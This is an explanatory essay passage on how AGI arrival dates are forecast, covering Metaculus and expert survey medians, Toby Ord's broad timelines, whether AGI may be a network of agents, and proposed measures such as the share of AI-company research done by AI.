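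Metaculus has an easier question about "weakly general" AI, and the median forecast from about 1,800 forecasters is 23 August 2028. This question also requires a unified system, but the system has to pass only four tests: a conversation, a language puzzle, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. Passing them is far from being able to do the full range of intellectual tasks.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters, sets a much higher standard, requiring AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on a survey in April and May, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Without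 that assumption, the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving would be later.

Under this standard, a panel judges performance, so a network could count if most panellists were willing to call it an AI. But two forecasters who agree about everything that will happen could still give different dates if they disagree about whether a network counts. Different definitions also explain part of the 18-year gap between the Metaculus and expert medians. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists using the same words to forecast very different things as a common mistake.

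A forecaster can avoid deciding whether AGI will be a single model or a network by asking about its effects. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. Either a single model or a network could do this. His median is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. He thinks the median alone is misleading, because most people hear a single year as a confident prediction.

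### Arriving without a date

Ord compares the approach to AGI with walking up a mountain into a cloud. The mist thickens gradually, so the hikers can't say exactly when they entered the cloud, though later they can all agree that they were inside it. The same difficulty arises with any gradual progress, but a network may not even have a release date.

Suppose a network fails at 20% of human intellectual tasks in 2026 and that share halves every year. Someone who requires success on 90% of tasks would date AGI to 2027, and someone who requires 99% would date it to 2031. The date would also depend on which agents they counted as part of the network and how much human help they allowed. A patchwork AGI could stop being an AGI if a company withdrew an agent that the others couldn't replace.

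Forecasters could instead track measures that don't require a date of arrival. The most direct is the share of intellectual tasks that the best available network can complete without people. Another is how much better that network does than the best single agent with the same tools and total computation. If this gap stays small while both improve, AGI will probably arrive as a single system, or as a single system and a network at about the same time. If the gap grows, tests of single models will increasingly underestimate what AI can do.

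Forecasters would need data from inside AI companies to find out whether AI research is speeding itself up. Chan and colleagues want companies to report the share of research that AI does, how fast algorithms are improving, and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Anthropic already publishes some of this data. By its own count, the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. But this share only measures who does the work, so progress could stay at the same pace even if the share reached 100%.
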